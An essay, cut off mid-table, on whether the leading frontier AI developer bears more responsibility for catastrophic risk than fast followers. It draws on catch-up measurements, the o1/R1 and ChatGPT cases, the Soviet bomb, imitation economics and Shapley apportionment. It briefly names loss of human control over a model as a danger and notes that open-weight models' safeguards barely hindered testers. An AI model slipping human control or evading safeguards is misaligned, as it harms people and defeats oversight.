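# Whether the Frontier Leader in AI Bears More Responsibility for Catastrophic Risk than Fast Followers

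## Who is the leader, who is a fast follower, and what is responsibility for a risk?

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These systems write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and the same abilities could do great harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the American companies, names cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over a model as dangers that depend on how developers build AI. Usually one company reaches a new level of capability first and others reach it some months later. People who worry about catastrophe disagree about whether the company in front bears more responsibility for the risk than the companies close behind it.

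In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 as a closed model. Customers use it through a service that Anthropic controls, so the company can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Four months later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run a private copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares the two models on 70 short hacking exercises, where they succeeded about equally often. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Safeguards barely hindered the testers when they used the open-weight models, and nobody can withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it.

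Suppose a criminal group uses GLM-5.2 to break into a hospital's network. On one view, Anthropic and the other companies that reached this level first bear much of the responsibility, because they showed that it was possible and gave everyone else a reason to hurry. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks that a careful company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, a strategy he calls the "race to the top", and that leading strengthens this pull, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The opposite view is that Z.ai bears more responsibility, because it permanently gave up control of its model while Anthropic kept control of its own. AISI's comparison is not enough to decide between these views. Equal scores four months apart do not show that Opus 4.6 contributed anything to GLM-5.2, and good scores on test exercises only loosely indicate how much damage a model could do to a defended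 network.

### Naming the leader

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached by a given time. The frontier leader is the developer whose best model, released or not, sets that level. A fast follower is a developer that reaches the leader's level within months, largely by building on what the leader has shown to work. The lead is the time by which the leader is ahead of the next developer, usually measured in months.

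These definitions are hard to apply. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its May 2026 figures put Codex at 155.9 and Opus at 155.3, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. Two weeks after those releases, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 156.6, and two weeks after that, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reached 157.7. The top place therefore went from OpenAI to Google and back within a month, by margins far smaller than the uncertainty. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have learned from the other's 5 February release before making its own, so it would be a mistake to call either one a follower of the other.

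This month was not unusual. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a count by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, OpenAI's o1 led it for just over three months, and no other model has led for as long as o1. The lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4, to June 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The median is per model, so some of the turnover may be a company replacing its own best model, in which case that company was still the leader.

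Which company leads also depends on the test. In November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but was three points behind it on the index of Artificial Analysis, another company that combines test results. Two weeks later, in *AI #197*, he called Astra the latest frontier model, complained that it had become less useful in many ways, and said that he still did most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5, an older model. One user's habits are weak evidence, but a company can clearly lead on tests without leading in use.

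It is harder still for outsiders to tell who leads when a developer has built a model but not released it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports a post of October 2026 in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic led during the weeks when the public index showed OpenAI and Google trading places. His word is the main evidence for the size of that lead, and he has an interest in it. AISI provides some outside support for the model's strength. It counts the preview version of Mythos that it saw in April, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from the same month, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed, which also suggests that OpenAI was not far behind by then.

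The lead usually changes hands every seven weeks, so it changes two or three times in the roughly four months an open-weight developer takes to catch up. By then, the company that developer has caught up with has often lost the lead. For most arguments about responsibility, it is more useful to ask who first reached a particular capability, such as a given level of hacking skill, than who leads today.

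### How long catching up takes

Several groups have measured the delay, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects many of the figures. The newest, from October 2026, is longer than the general figure from the spring.

| Comparison | Delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight against best closed models, general ability | about 3 months | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| The same, from January 2026 on | 4 months, or 8 ECI points | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
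| GLM-5.2 against Opus 4.6, short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI, 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 against Opus 4.5, long simulated attacks | just under 7 months | AISI, 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 against closed models, Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Open-weight against closed models, judging photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Chinese against American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

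Not all the rows compare the same groups. Open-weight models usually come from followers, but OpenAI also published one, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, yet the average gap for Chinese models is longer than the four months for open-weight models in 2026. This may be because the Chinese average goes back to 2023 and includes early gaps of more than a year.

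The size of the gap also depends on what is being tested. AISI's long simulated attacks include a 32-step break-in to a corporate network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, ending about where Opus 4.5 had, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. It also did little to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the results may slightly understate their ability. Over most of 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months and concluded that the gap was closing. Later tests cast some doubt on that conclusion. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed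 the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart tested it on real flaws in the Chrome browser.

"Months behind" usually measures only the age of the level a follower has matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) describes the usual calculation, which takes a model released on date D with score S, finds the earliest date T on which any closed model had reached S, and reports D − T. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Nobody can know how long the follower will need to reach 60 until it gets there, and if the frontier is speeding up, the delay can stay short while the gap in ability grows. AISI similarly cautions that its own result doesn't show how soon open-weight models will repeat the jumps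 of Mythos and GPT-5.5.

Catching up took longer at first. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a test of machine-learning coding, found that more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4's ability. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1, the first strong open-weight model of that type, followed four months later.

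Most estimates from late 2026 put China about half a year behind the United States. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Amodei's essay of November 2026, quoted in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He gives these figures to explain why delaying Anthropic's next model by six weeks is a real sacrifice, which looks bigger if the leads are shorter. His range is still close to the independent measurements, and its upper end allows for something they miss. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that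 Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article would therefore add about two months to the American lead. That figure is a personal estimate, but the direction of the correction seems right.

### Followers by choice and by necessity

Some companies have said openly that they would rather be second. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, described the company's strategy as "to really play a very tight second, given the capital-intensiveness of these models" (NBC San Diego, *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*). He called this approach "off-frontier" and said that by staying three or six months behind, Microsoft could give the same answers more cheaply and concentrate on particular uses. Building the world's best model first, he said, would only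 duplicate a very expensive effort. These are business reasons, and he did not claim that waiting was safer.

Microsoft could wait because OpenAI's models already ran inside its products. Its agreement with OpenAI also limited Suleyman's work (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*). After those limits were loosened, Microsoft set out in November 2025 to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. In June 2026 Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft's own models were "neck and neck with essentially what was state of the art" a few months earlier, so Microsoft is still a few months behind, but no longer by choice. He said that Microsoft would catch up and that it refuses to distil, that is, to train its models on the outputs of another company's models.

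The strategy that outsiders most often describe as "fast follow" is China's. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Chinese planners expect to need about ten years to catch up with American chip production. Until then they accept weaker models, but hope to keep the gap to one or two years, instead of four or five, by smuggling chips and adopting American advances. Meanwhile they put AI to work in factories, robots and weapons faster than the United States does. The essay acknowledges that this comes mostly from personal conversations, but says that Dean Ball, an analyst who worked on the Trump administration's AI plan, reaches similar conclusions. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* that the two countries think of the competition in "profoundly different ways", with the American economy making a highly leveraged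 bet on ever more capable models.

This reading is uncertain. The gaps that Epoch AI has measured, 4 to 14 months, are mostly shorter than the one or two years that the strategy supposedly tolerates. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that American commentators often mistake China's stated ambitions for achievements, and it is easy to make the same mistake about a stated strategy. American companies also have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, by 80,000 Hours' count, so a Chinese company may trail because it cannot get the chips, whatever its government prefers. Astral Codex Ten itself, which says that China's leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek. The reason a company follows matters for judging it, because a company that would lead if it could deserves no credit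 for holding back.

### Four senses of responsibility

When people argue over who is responsible for the hospital break-in, they may mean four different things by "responsible". Causal contribution is how much an actor's conduct changes the probability, size or date of a harm. Blame is the moral criticism an actor deserves for its part in a harm or a risk. Liability is the obligation to pay for a harm. The duty to reduce risk is what an actor must do from now on, whatever its past role.

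A dog bite shows how these kinds of responsibility can fall on different people. A woman asks her neighbour to walk her dog. The leash snaps because the manufacturer, to save money, used a clip it knew was weak, and the dog bites a cyclist. The neighbour causally contributed to the bite, since it wouldn't have happened if he had stayed at home, but he did nothing wrong. The manufacturer deserves the blame. The owner wasn't there, but the dog-bite laws of many American states make her pay the cyclist anyway, although she may be able to recover the money from the manufacturer. Immediately after the bite, the neighbour must catch the dog before it reaches somebody else, because he is the one there.

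An AI company can be in the neighbour's position. It may have done a great deal to bring a risk forward but deserve little blame because it took every reasonable care, and still have the most pressing duty to act because it is best placed to do so. It can also be in the manufacturer's position. Saying that the leader "bears more responsibility" does not make clear which of the two is meant, and evidence for one sense of responsibility is often not evidence for another. For instance, a measured catch-up time is evidence about causal contribution, but it does not by itself show that anybody behaved badly.

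Amodei's proposal for the law makes liability depend on blame. He wants AI companies to answer for harms they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under such a rule, the dog's owner would owe the cyclist nothing, and a leader that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing for an attack with a follower's model, however much its example had helped the follower. Both Amodei and Mowshowitz think that liability alone is not enough to keep people safe. One reason is that courts mostly order payment after a harm, and the catastrophe in question has not happened. A company can be blamed for exposing people to a danger, and can have a duty to reduce it, before any harm occurs.

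The amount of risk to divide up also depends on whether one measures absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total probability of catastrophe associated with a model, or with all models together. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as a world that already has a rival's model. Some companies' safety policies allow them to use this kind of baseline.

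## How much do followers depend on the leader going first?

GLM-5.2 came four months after Opus 4.6, but that gap doesn't show when Z.ai would have built it if no American company had gone first. Without an example to work from, Z.ai might have needed years longer, or it might have been about to build much the same model anyway. The longer it would have needed, the more the leading companies contributed to the hospital's attackers having that model.

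People who hold the leader responsible usually argue that going first helps followers by proving that something can be done, giving hints about how to do it, showing that customers will pay for it, and putting pressure on rivals and investors. Followers can also copy more directly, by training on a leader's outputs or building on open weights.

### What a leader gives away

A research team that doesn't know whether a method works has to weigh its cost against the chance that it fails. Suppose a company is considering a project that costs $100 million, would earn $300 million if it succeeded, and has a one-in-five chance of success. The expected earnings are $60 million, so the company doesn't start. Then a rival announces that it has done the same thing, without explaining how. The company now puts its own chance at 80%, which raises the expected earnings to $240 million, so it starts. The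 mathematician Norbert Wiener made this point about nuclear weapons in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He thought the most important thing anyone could publish about them was that they existed, because a scientist works differently on a problem he knows has an answer.

Leaders usually give away more than that. Outsiders can see a model's price, speed and output, and staff change jobs. Hints like these shorten the search. If ten methods look equally promising, only one works and each takes six months to try, a team that tries them one at a time will need 33 months on average. A hint that rules out eight of the ten cuts the average to nine months.

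The leader shows other companies whether people will pay for a product, which they can't learn in a laboratory. It also alarms rivals, who fear losing business, and governments, which fear losing out on a technology, and it prompts investors to look for the next company to back. These effects mostly lead followers to start sooner and spend more, while proof that something can be done and hints about how to do it speed up their research.

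One release can do all of this at once, which makes it hard to tell what mattered. It is easier to tell when the followers already had some of these things or the leader tried to withhold some of them.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it published test scores and a few samples of the model's reasoning. It said it had taught the model to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It added that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It didn't publish the training recipe, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Followers therefore had clear proof that the approach worked but fairly little information about how to reproduce it. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview and released R1 in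 January 2025.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, from a model that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek gave the model questions in mathematics, coding and logic that a program could mark. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the program rewarded those that were correct and properly laid out. Training then made the answers that beat their group's average more likely. This training included no examples of good reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches.

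Some of this did not come from OpenAI. DeepSeek published the training algorithm, GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. It credits two of its staff, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with showing that rewards for correct results alone produce long chains of reasoning. OpenAI's announcement had not revealed that such a simple reward would be enough.

The credit to Wang and Guo is undated, though, so it doesn't show whether they made their discovery before o1 came out in September 2024. If they did, o1 gave DeepSeek little beyond encouragement. If they made it later, they already knew that longer reasoning improves results and that reinforcement learning can produce it. When DeepSeek first published R1, it described OpenAI's o1 models as the first to improve by lengthening their reasoning and compared R1's scores with theirs, so it was at least measuring itself against a known target.

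DeepSeek also admits that the underlying model may have picked up some knowledge from OpenAI's models indirectly, because the web pages in its training data contained many answers those models had written. DeepSeek says it did not include these answers on purpose. OpenAI claimed to have evidence of deliberate distillation. Amodei said in a ChinaTalk interview after R1's release that he had not looked closely at that evidence and could not judge it.

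Other companies also released reasoning models soon after o1-preview. Alibaba released a preview of one in November 2024, and Google released one in December. Moonshot AI published Kimi k1.5, which it had also trained by rewarding correct answers, on the same day as R1. These teams may have been about to make the same discovery, or they could equally have been responding to the announcement of o1-preview. But four months is very little time to build a working model of this kind from nothing, so most of these companies had probably done much of the groundwork already.

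Amodei's reading of R1 supports the same conclusion. He told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer for over a year. R1 contained real innovations, he said, but it fit an existing trend in which the cost of a given ability fell about fourfold a year. He was arguing for tighter limits on chip exports, so he had a reason to treat DeepSeek as a serious rival whose success was predictable. His point is also more about cost than about who discovered what. Even with these caveats, o1 probably brought R1 forward by months rather than years.

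### ChatGPT and its rivals

ChatGPT is almost the opposite case, because OpenAI's main rivals already knew how to build something like it. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, using a refined descendant of GPT-3, which it had offered to programmers since 2020. Google had shown LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and had kept it for safety research.

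Before ChatGPT, rivals lacked evidence that the public wanted a chatbot. The bank UBS estimated, according to Reuters, that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The New York Times had already reported in December that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, and the Chinese company Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days later. Investors also moved quickly. Microsoft announced a new investment of several billion dollars in OpenAI in January, and the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million in June, a few weeks after it was founded.

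Nobody develops a large language model from nothing in ten weeks, so Google must have had most of Bard already when ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT affected when Google released a chatbot far more than when it could have released one. Anthropic similarly said that it began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. It had held back partly because it did not want to speed up the field, and it stopped holding back after another company had gone first.

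OpenAI set off this rush with a model weaker than its best. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but kept it private until March 2023. So OpenAI was probably the frontier leader when it released ChatGPT, but its rivals reacted to the weaker model, which they could see people using. For this kind of acceleration, a convenient product mattered more than the highest capability. If OpenAI deserves criticism for the rush, it is for releasing ChatGPT, and a company that was not leading could have earned the same criticism by releasing the same product.

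Without OpenAI, somebody else would probably have found a mass market for chatbots before long, though nobody knows whether that would have taken three months or two years. The start-up Character.AI had already opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022.

### The Soviet bomb

People often cite the Soviet atomic bomb to show how much a follower gains from knowing that something is possible. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Two weeks later, Stalin set up a committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American intelligence had estimated that July that the most probable date was mid-1953.

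However, Soviet scientists had much more information than the news from Hiroshima. On 12 August 1945 the American government published an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth, which described several ways of separating the kind of uranium used in bombs and reported that large reactors had produced plutonium. It left out implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the plutonium with explosives, but spies supplied that. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American project, had passed on a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before anyone had tested one. Soviet scientists had a design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but their first bomb closely copied the American one, which was known to work.

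The Soviet programme had also begun before anyone had shown that an atomic bomb would work. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which he took as a sign of a secret weapons project. A small Soviet project started the following year. A leader's secrecy can itself be a hint to followers, and other AI companies could draw a similar conclusion if a leading company suddenly went silent on a subject.

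This makes it hard to say how much it helped just to know that a bomb could work. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. His estimate doesn't include the effects of the Smyth report or Hiroshima. Hiroshima probably mattered most because it persuaded Stalin to spend enormous sums, which is closer to pressure on a rival than to scientific help.

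Even with all this help, the full-scale Soviet effort took four years to produce a working bomb, whereas the American project took just under three after the army took it over in August 1942. The Soviet Union was short of uranium and had to build a new industry in a country that the war had wrecked. A follower can know exactly what to do and still lack the materials, and Chinese AI companies face a milder version of this problem with computer chips.

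### What imitation costs, and who profits from it

Economists have measured how much easier it is to come second in ordinary industries. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, summarises his 1981 study with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. For each product, they compared how much money and time the innovator and a legal imitator needed, from applied research to the start of sales. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the researchers relied on detailed estimates from the innovating company.

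On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long, but for about half the products it cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the innovator had practical know-how that outsiders could not easily get. Patents did not help innovators much. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and the companies estimated that a patent had typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%.

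Imitating a product usually costs less than developing it, but the cost is usually still substantial. Scherer (2015) writes that imitators can spend much less than the first mover when they benefit from its knowledge, but may have to spend as much and take as long on a product such as a new airliner. He cites a 1987 survey by Richard Levin and colleagues, in which copying a major unpatented product cost more than half of the original research budget in 86% of industries.

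These figures only partly transfer to AI. Mansfield compared an imitator with the innovator, not with the same imitator working alone. If the two companies are equally able, a ratio of 70% means that the example saved the imitator about 30% of the time. If the imitator is weaker, the example could have saved it far more. The study also measures time from when the imitator begins its research, so it misses any effect the innovator had on that starting date, which was ChatGPT's main effect on Google.

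Who profits also bears on responsibility, since many people think that whoever gains from a risk should answer for it. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using books and articles mostly written while each market was forming. They defined a pioneer as the first company to sell in a category. In the 36 categories with full results, 47% of pioneers had failed, meaning that sales under their original brand had ended. Pioneers held 10% of the market on average and still led in only 11% of categories.

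The companies that did well often came later. Golder and Tellis looked separately at "early leaders", the companies with the largest share while the market was first growing quickly. They entered 13 years after the pioneer on average. They held 28% of the market, and only 8% failed. For example, 3M started selling photocopiers in 1950, and Xerox, which most people remember as the pioneer, started in 1959.

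Earlier studies had found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets. Golder and Tellis attribute much of the gap between that and their own lower figure to two flaws in those studies, which left out failed companies and let companies classify themselves. In the main earlier database, 52% of companies called themselves pioneers. The surviving pioneers in Golder and Tellis's sample had an average share of 19%, so leaving out failures explains only part of the gap. A critic interviewed by the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought the 47% failure rate was too high, because many start-ups disappear when their owners sell them at a profit. That is a reasonable objection to the word "failure", but it does not affect the small share of pioneers that still led.

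Golder and Tellis's study weakens the argument that the leader must bear the greatest responsibility because it will collect the greatest reward. Followers sometimes collect most of the reward, and if so, they bear more responsibility by the same argument. But the study is weak evidence that today's AI leader will lose to its followers. Its sample includes many consumer goods, such as cereal, razors and nappies, and the winners arrived years later, not months. An AI company that keeps renewing its lead also looks more like the study's early leader than its pioneer.

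Companies still go first because a temporary lead can be profitable enough. Mansfield found that innovators often expected their products to make money even if imitators appeared within a few years. Jovanovic and Wang (2025) likewise argue in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* that where legal protection is weak, innovators depend on their lead to recover what they spent. In their model, slowing the spread of an idea to lengthen that lead makes society worse off. Slowing the spread of a dangerous capability could have a different effect, because each new company that has it adds danger as well as benefit.

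### Would somebody else have found it anyway?

The main objection to the assumption that followers needed the leader is that discoveries tend to arrive when the field is ready for them, whoever is first. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) reports that they searched the period from 1420 to 1901 and found, for example, five people with a claim to the steamboat and at least six with a claim to the electric railway. They argued that once railways and electric motors both existed, somebody was bound to combine them.

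The sociologist Robert Merton developed this idea in a 1961 paper and again in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). In the later paper, he writes that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He thinks the first discoverer can still make a difference, because a scientific genius makes discoveries that many other scientists would eventually have made between them. Similarly, a leading AI company could be doing in one year what several followers would have worked out piece by piece in three.

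Merton also warns that we usually see only the people who succeeded. We don't know how many others were working on the same problem without solving it, so we can't tell how many it takes to make a discovery likely by a given date.

Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, adds that a list of famous simultaneous discoveries doesn't show how often they happen, and he collects several attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, two teams worked independently on about 2.9% of proteins. Only about 0.02% of successful US patent applications were involved in disputes at the patent office over who had invented something first.

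Clancy calculates that if somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing an idea each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will publish it within 20 years. That would make most discoveries far from inevitable. He cautions that the yearly chance may change as knowledge grows, and that important ideas may differ from typical ones. He thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people already know will be big.

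The second weakness matters a great deal for AI, because building more capable models is a very clear example of an idea that everyone knows is big. Several rich companies work on it with similar methods and hire from one another. The general rate of 2–3% is therefore much too low for most frontier advances, and the objection from simultaneous discovery is stronger in AI than in science as a whole.

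However, the leader helps to create these conditions. Merton's account requires many researchers to be paying attention to the same problem, and ChatGPT attracted a great deal of that attention. Clancy also describes how scientists on opposing sides lost contact during the First World War. The share of citations going to work from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. So although rival AI companies now make similar discoveries at about the same time, this does not prove that each would have made them without the others.

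### Years brought forward

If somebody else would have got there eventually, the leader changes the date of a capability and not whether it ever arrives. That effect has a simple formula:

**years brought forward = the follower's date working alone − the follower's date when copying**

The date a follower reaches a capability by copying is the leader's date plus the follower's catch-up time. If the leader gets there in year 2 and the follower needs half a year to catch up, the follower gets there in year 2.5. The leader has then sped the follower up by 2.5 years if the follower would have taken until year 5 alone, but by only half a year if it would have taken until year 3.

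| Follower's date alone | Leader's date | Catch-up time | Follower's date when copying | Years brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | Year 2 | 0.5 years | Year 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Year 3 | Year 2 | 0.5 years | Year 2.5 | 0.5 |

Catch-up time alone doesn't measure the leader's contribution, which is five times as large in the first row as in the second even though the delay is half a year in both. A short delay may mean that copying is easy, which makes the leader's example valuable, or that the follower was almost there anyway, which makes the example nearly worthless. To tell which, we would need to know when the follower would have got there alone, and nobody can observe that date. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after o1. If it would have produced the same model alone by July 2025, o1 brought R1 forward by half a year; if it would have taken until January 2027, by two years.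 DeepSeek's earlier work on GRPO and the speed of the other companies favour the lower figure.

The harm from an earlier date depends on what the world would have done with the extra time. Suppose the follower's model creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until good defences are ready, and the defences will be ready on a fixed date. Bringing the model forward by 2.5 years then adds about 2.5 percentage points of risk, and half a year adds about half a point. But people may start building defences only when they can see the danger. If building them takes the same number of years whenever the model arrives, the leader makes the dangerous period start earlier but not last longer. The real effect is probably in between, because some preparation, such as fixing old software, can begin early and some cannot.

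The formula also attributes to the leader everything that a follower could have learned from anyone, because "alone" means with nobody to copy. In practice, several companies are usually near the frontier. Suppose the follower that would need until year 5 alone could also copy a second company, which independently reaches the capability in year 2.5, half a year after the leader. Without the leader, the follower would copy the second company and arrive in year 3 instead of year 2.5, a delay of half a year. Removing only the second company would change nothing, but removing both would delay the follower by two and a half years.

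## How do the rules for dividing a shared risk rank leader and follower?

Even someone who knew how much two AI companies had together raised the risk of catastrophe would need a rule for dividing that increase between them. Lawyers and economists have several such rules, mostly for accidents and pollution, and different rules can rank a leader and a follower in opposite orders.

This example uses invented numbers and assumes there are only two developers. If only the leader builds advanced models, the risk of catastrophe is 4%. If only the follower builds them, the risk is 1%, because the follower has nothing to copy and doesn't get as far. If both build them, the risk is 10%, because the follower copies the leader and competition makes both companies move faster.

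The two solo risks, 4% and 1%, add up to only 5%. The other 5 percentage points arise only because both companies act. The rules differ mainly in which company they assign these 5 points to.

### Three rules and two rankings

The but-for test measures a company's contribution as the amount by which the risk would fall if that company alone had not acted. Without the leader, the risk would fall from 10% to 1%, a contribution of 9 points. Without the follower, it would fall from 10% to 4%, a contribution of 6 points. These add up to 15 points, although there are only 10 to share, because the test assigns each company all of the extra risk that arises only when both act.

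Charging in order assigns each company the risk it added when it acted. The leader acted first and raised the risk from nothing to 4%, so its share is 4 points. The follower then raised it from 4% to 10%, so its share is 6 points, including all of the extra risk.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, assigns each company the average risk it would add across all the orders in which the companies could have joined. The leader would add 4 points if it came first and 9 if it came second, an average of 6.5. The follower would add 1 point if it came first and 6 if it came second, an average of 3.5. With two companies, this gives each its solo risk plus half of the extra risk.

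| Rule | Leader | Follower | Total | Who gets the extra 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 9 | 6 | 15 | Each company, in full |
| Charging in order | 4 | 6 | 10 | The follower |
| Shapley value | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10 | Half each |

The leader contributed more to the risk according to the but-for test and the Shapley value, but the follower contributed more if we assign the risk in order. People who agree on every fact of this case could therefore still disagree about which company contributed more.

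The economists Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, propose two limits for courts dividing the cost of an injury among several wrongdoers. Each wrongdoer should pay at least for the damage it would have done alone, and at most for the damage that would not have happened without it. In the example, the leader's share must be between 4 and 9 points and the follower's between 1 and 6. Charging in order gives the leader its minimum and the follower its maximum, while the Shapley value is at the midpoint of both ranges. The limits allow either company to have the larger share, but they rule out using the but-for figures to split the 10 points, because those figures add up to more than 10.

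A stronger argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties that a court might want. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) explains what each would mean in law. The shares add up to the whole damage. Someone whose conduct adds nothing to the damage, whichever of the others also acted, pays nothing. Two people whose conduct had the same effect pay the same. And if a case involves two separate harms, each person pays the same total whether the court deals with the harms together or one at a time. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* uses very similar conditions to argue for the Shapley value when companies that fixed prices must share the compensation owed to their victims.

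These properties are attractive for dividing a bill, but equal treatment depends only on effects. If two companies had the same effect on the risk and one had been reckless, the Shapley value would still give them equal shares. The economist Peyton Young, whom Ferey and Dehez quote, warned that equal treatment is not plausible when the parties differ in some other way that we think matters. The Shapley value therefore measures causal contribution, and assigning blame requires a further step.

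### Why the follower's solo risk matters so much

Write L for the risk with the leader alone, F for the risk with the follower alone and B for the risk with both. The Shapley values are then:

**leader's share = ½ × (L + B − F)**

**follower's share = ½ × (F + B − L)**

The leader's share minus the follower's is L − F, because the total risk, B, cancels out. In the example, the difference is 4 − 1 = 3 points, which matches 6.5 − 3.5.

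The but-for figures are B − F for the leader and B − L for the follower, so the difference between them is also L − F. With two companies, the but-for test and the Shapley value therefore always give the same ranking and the same gap in points. They differ only in how much of the risk they assign to each company.

Two people can therefore disagree widely about the total risk from AI and still agree on the ranking. One may put the total risk in the example at 10% and the other at 40%. If both accept that the leader alone would create a 4% risk and the follower alone a 1% risk, both will find that the leader's Shapley value is 3 percentage points higher. If they disagree about the ranking, they must disagree about how much risk at least one of the companies would have created alone.

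In the table below, the leader's solo risk stays at 4% and the total at 10%, while the follower's solo risk varies. Each cell shows the leader's figure and then the follower's.

| Follower's solo risk | But-for test | Charging in order | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
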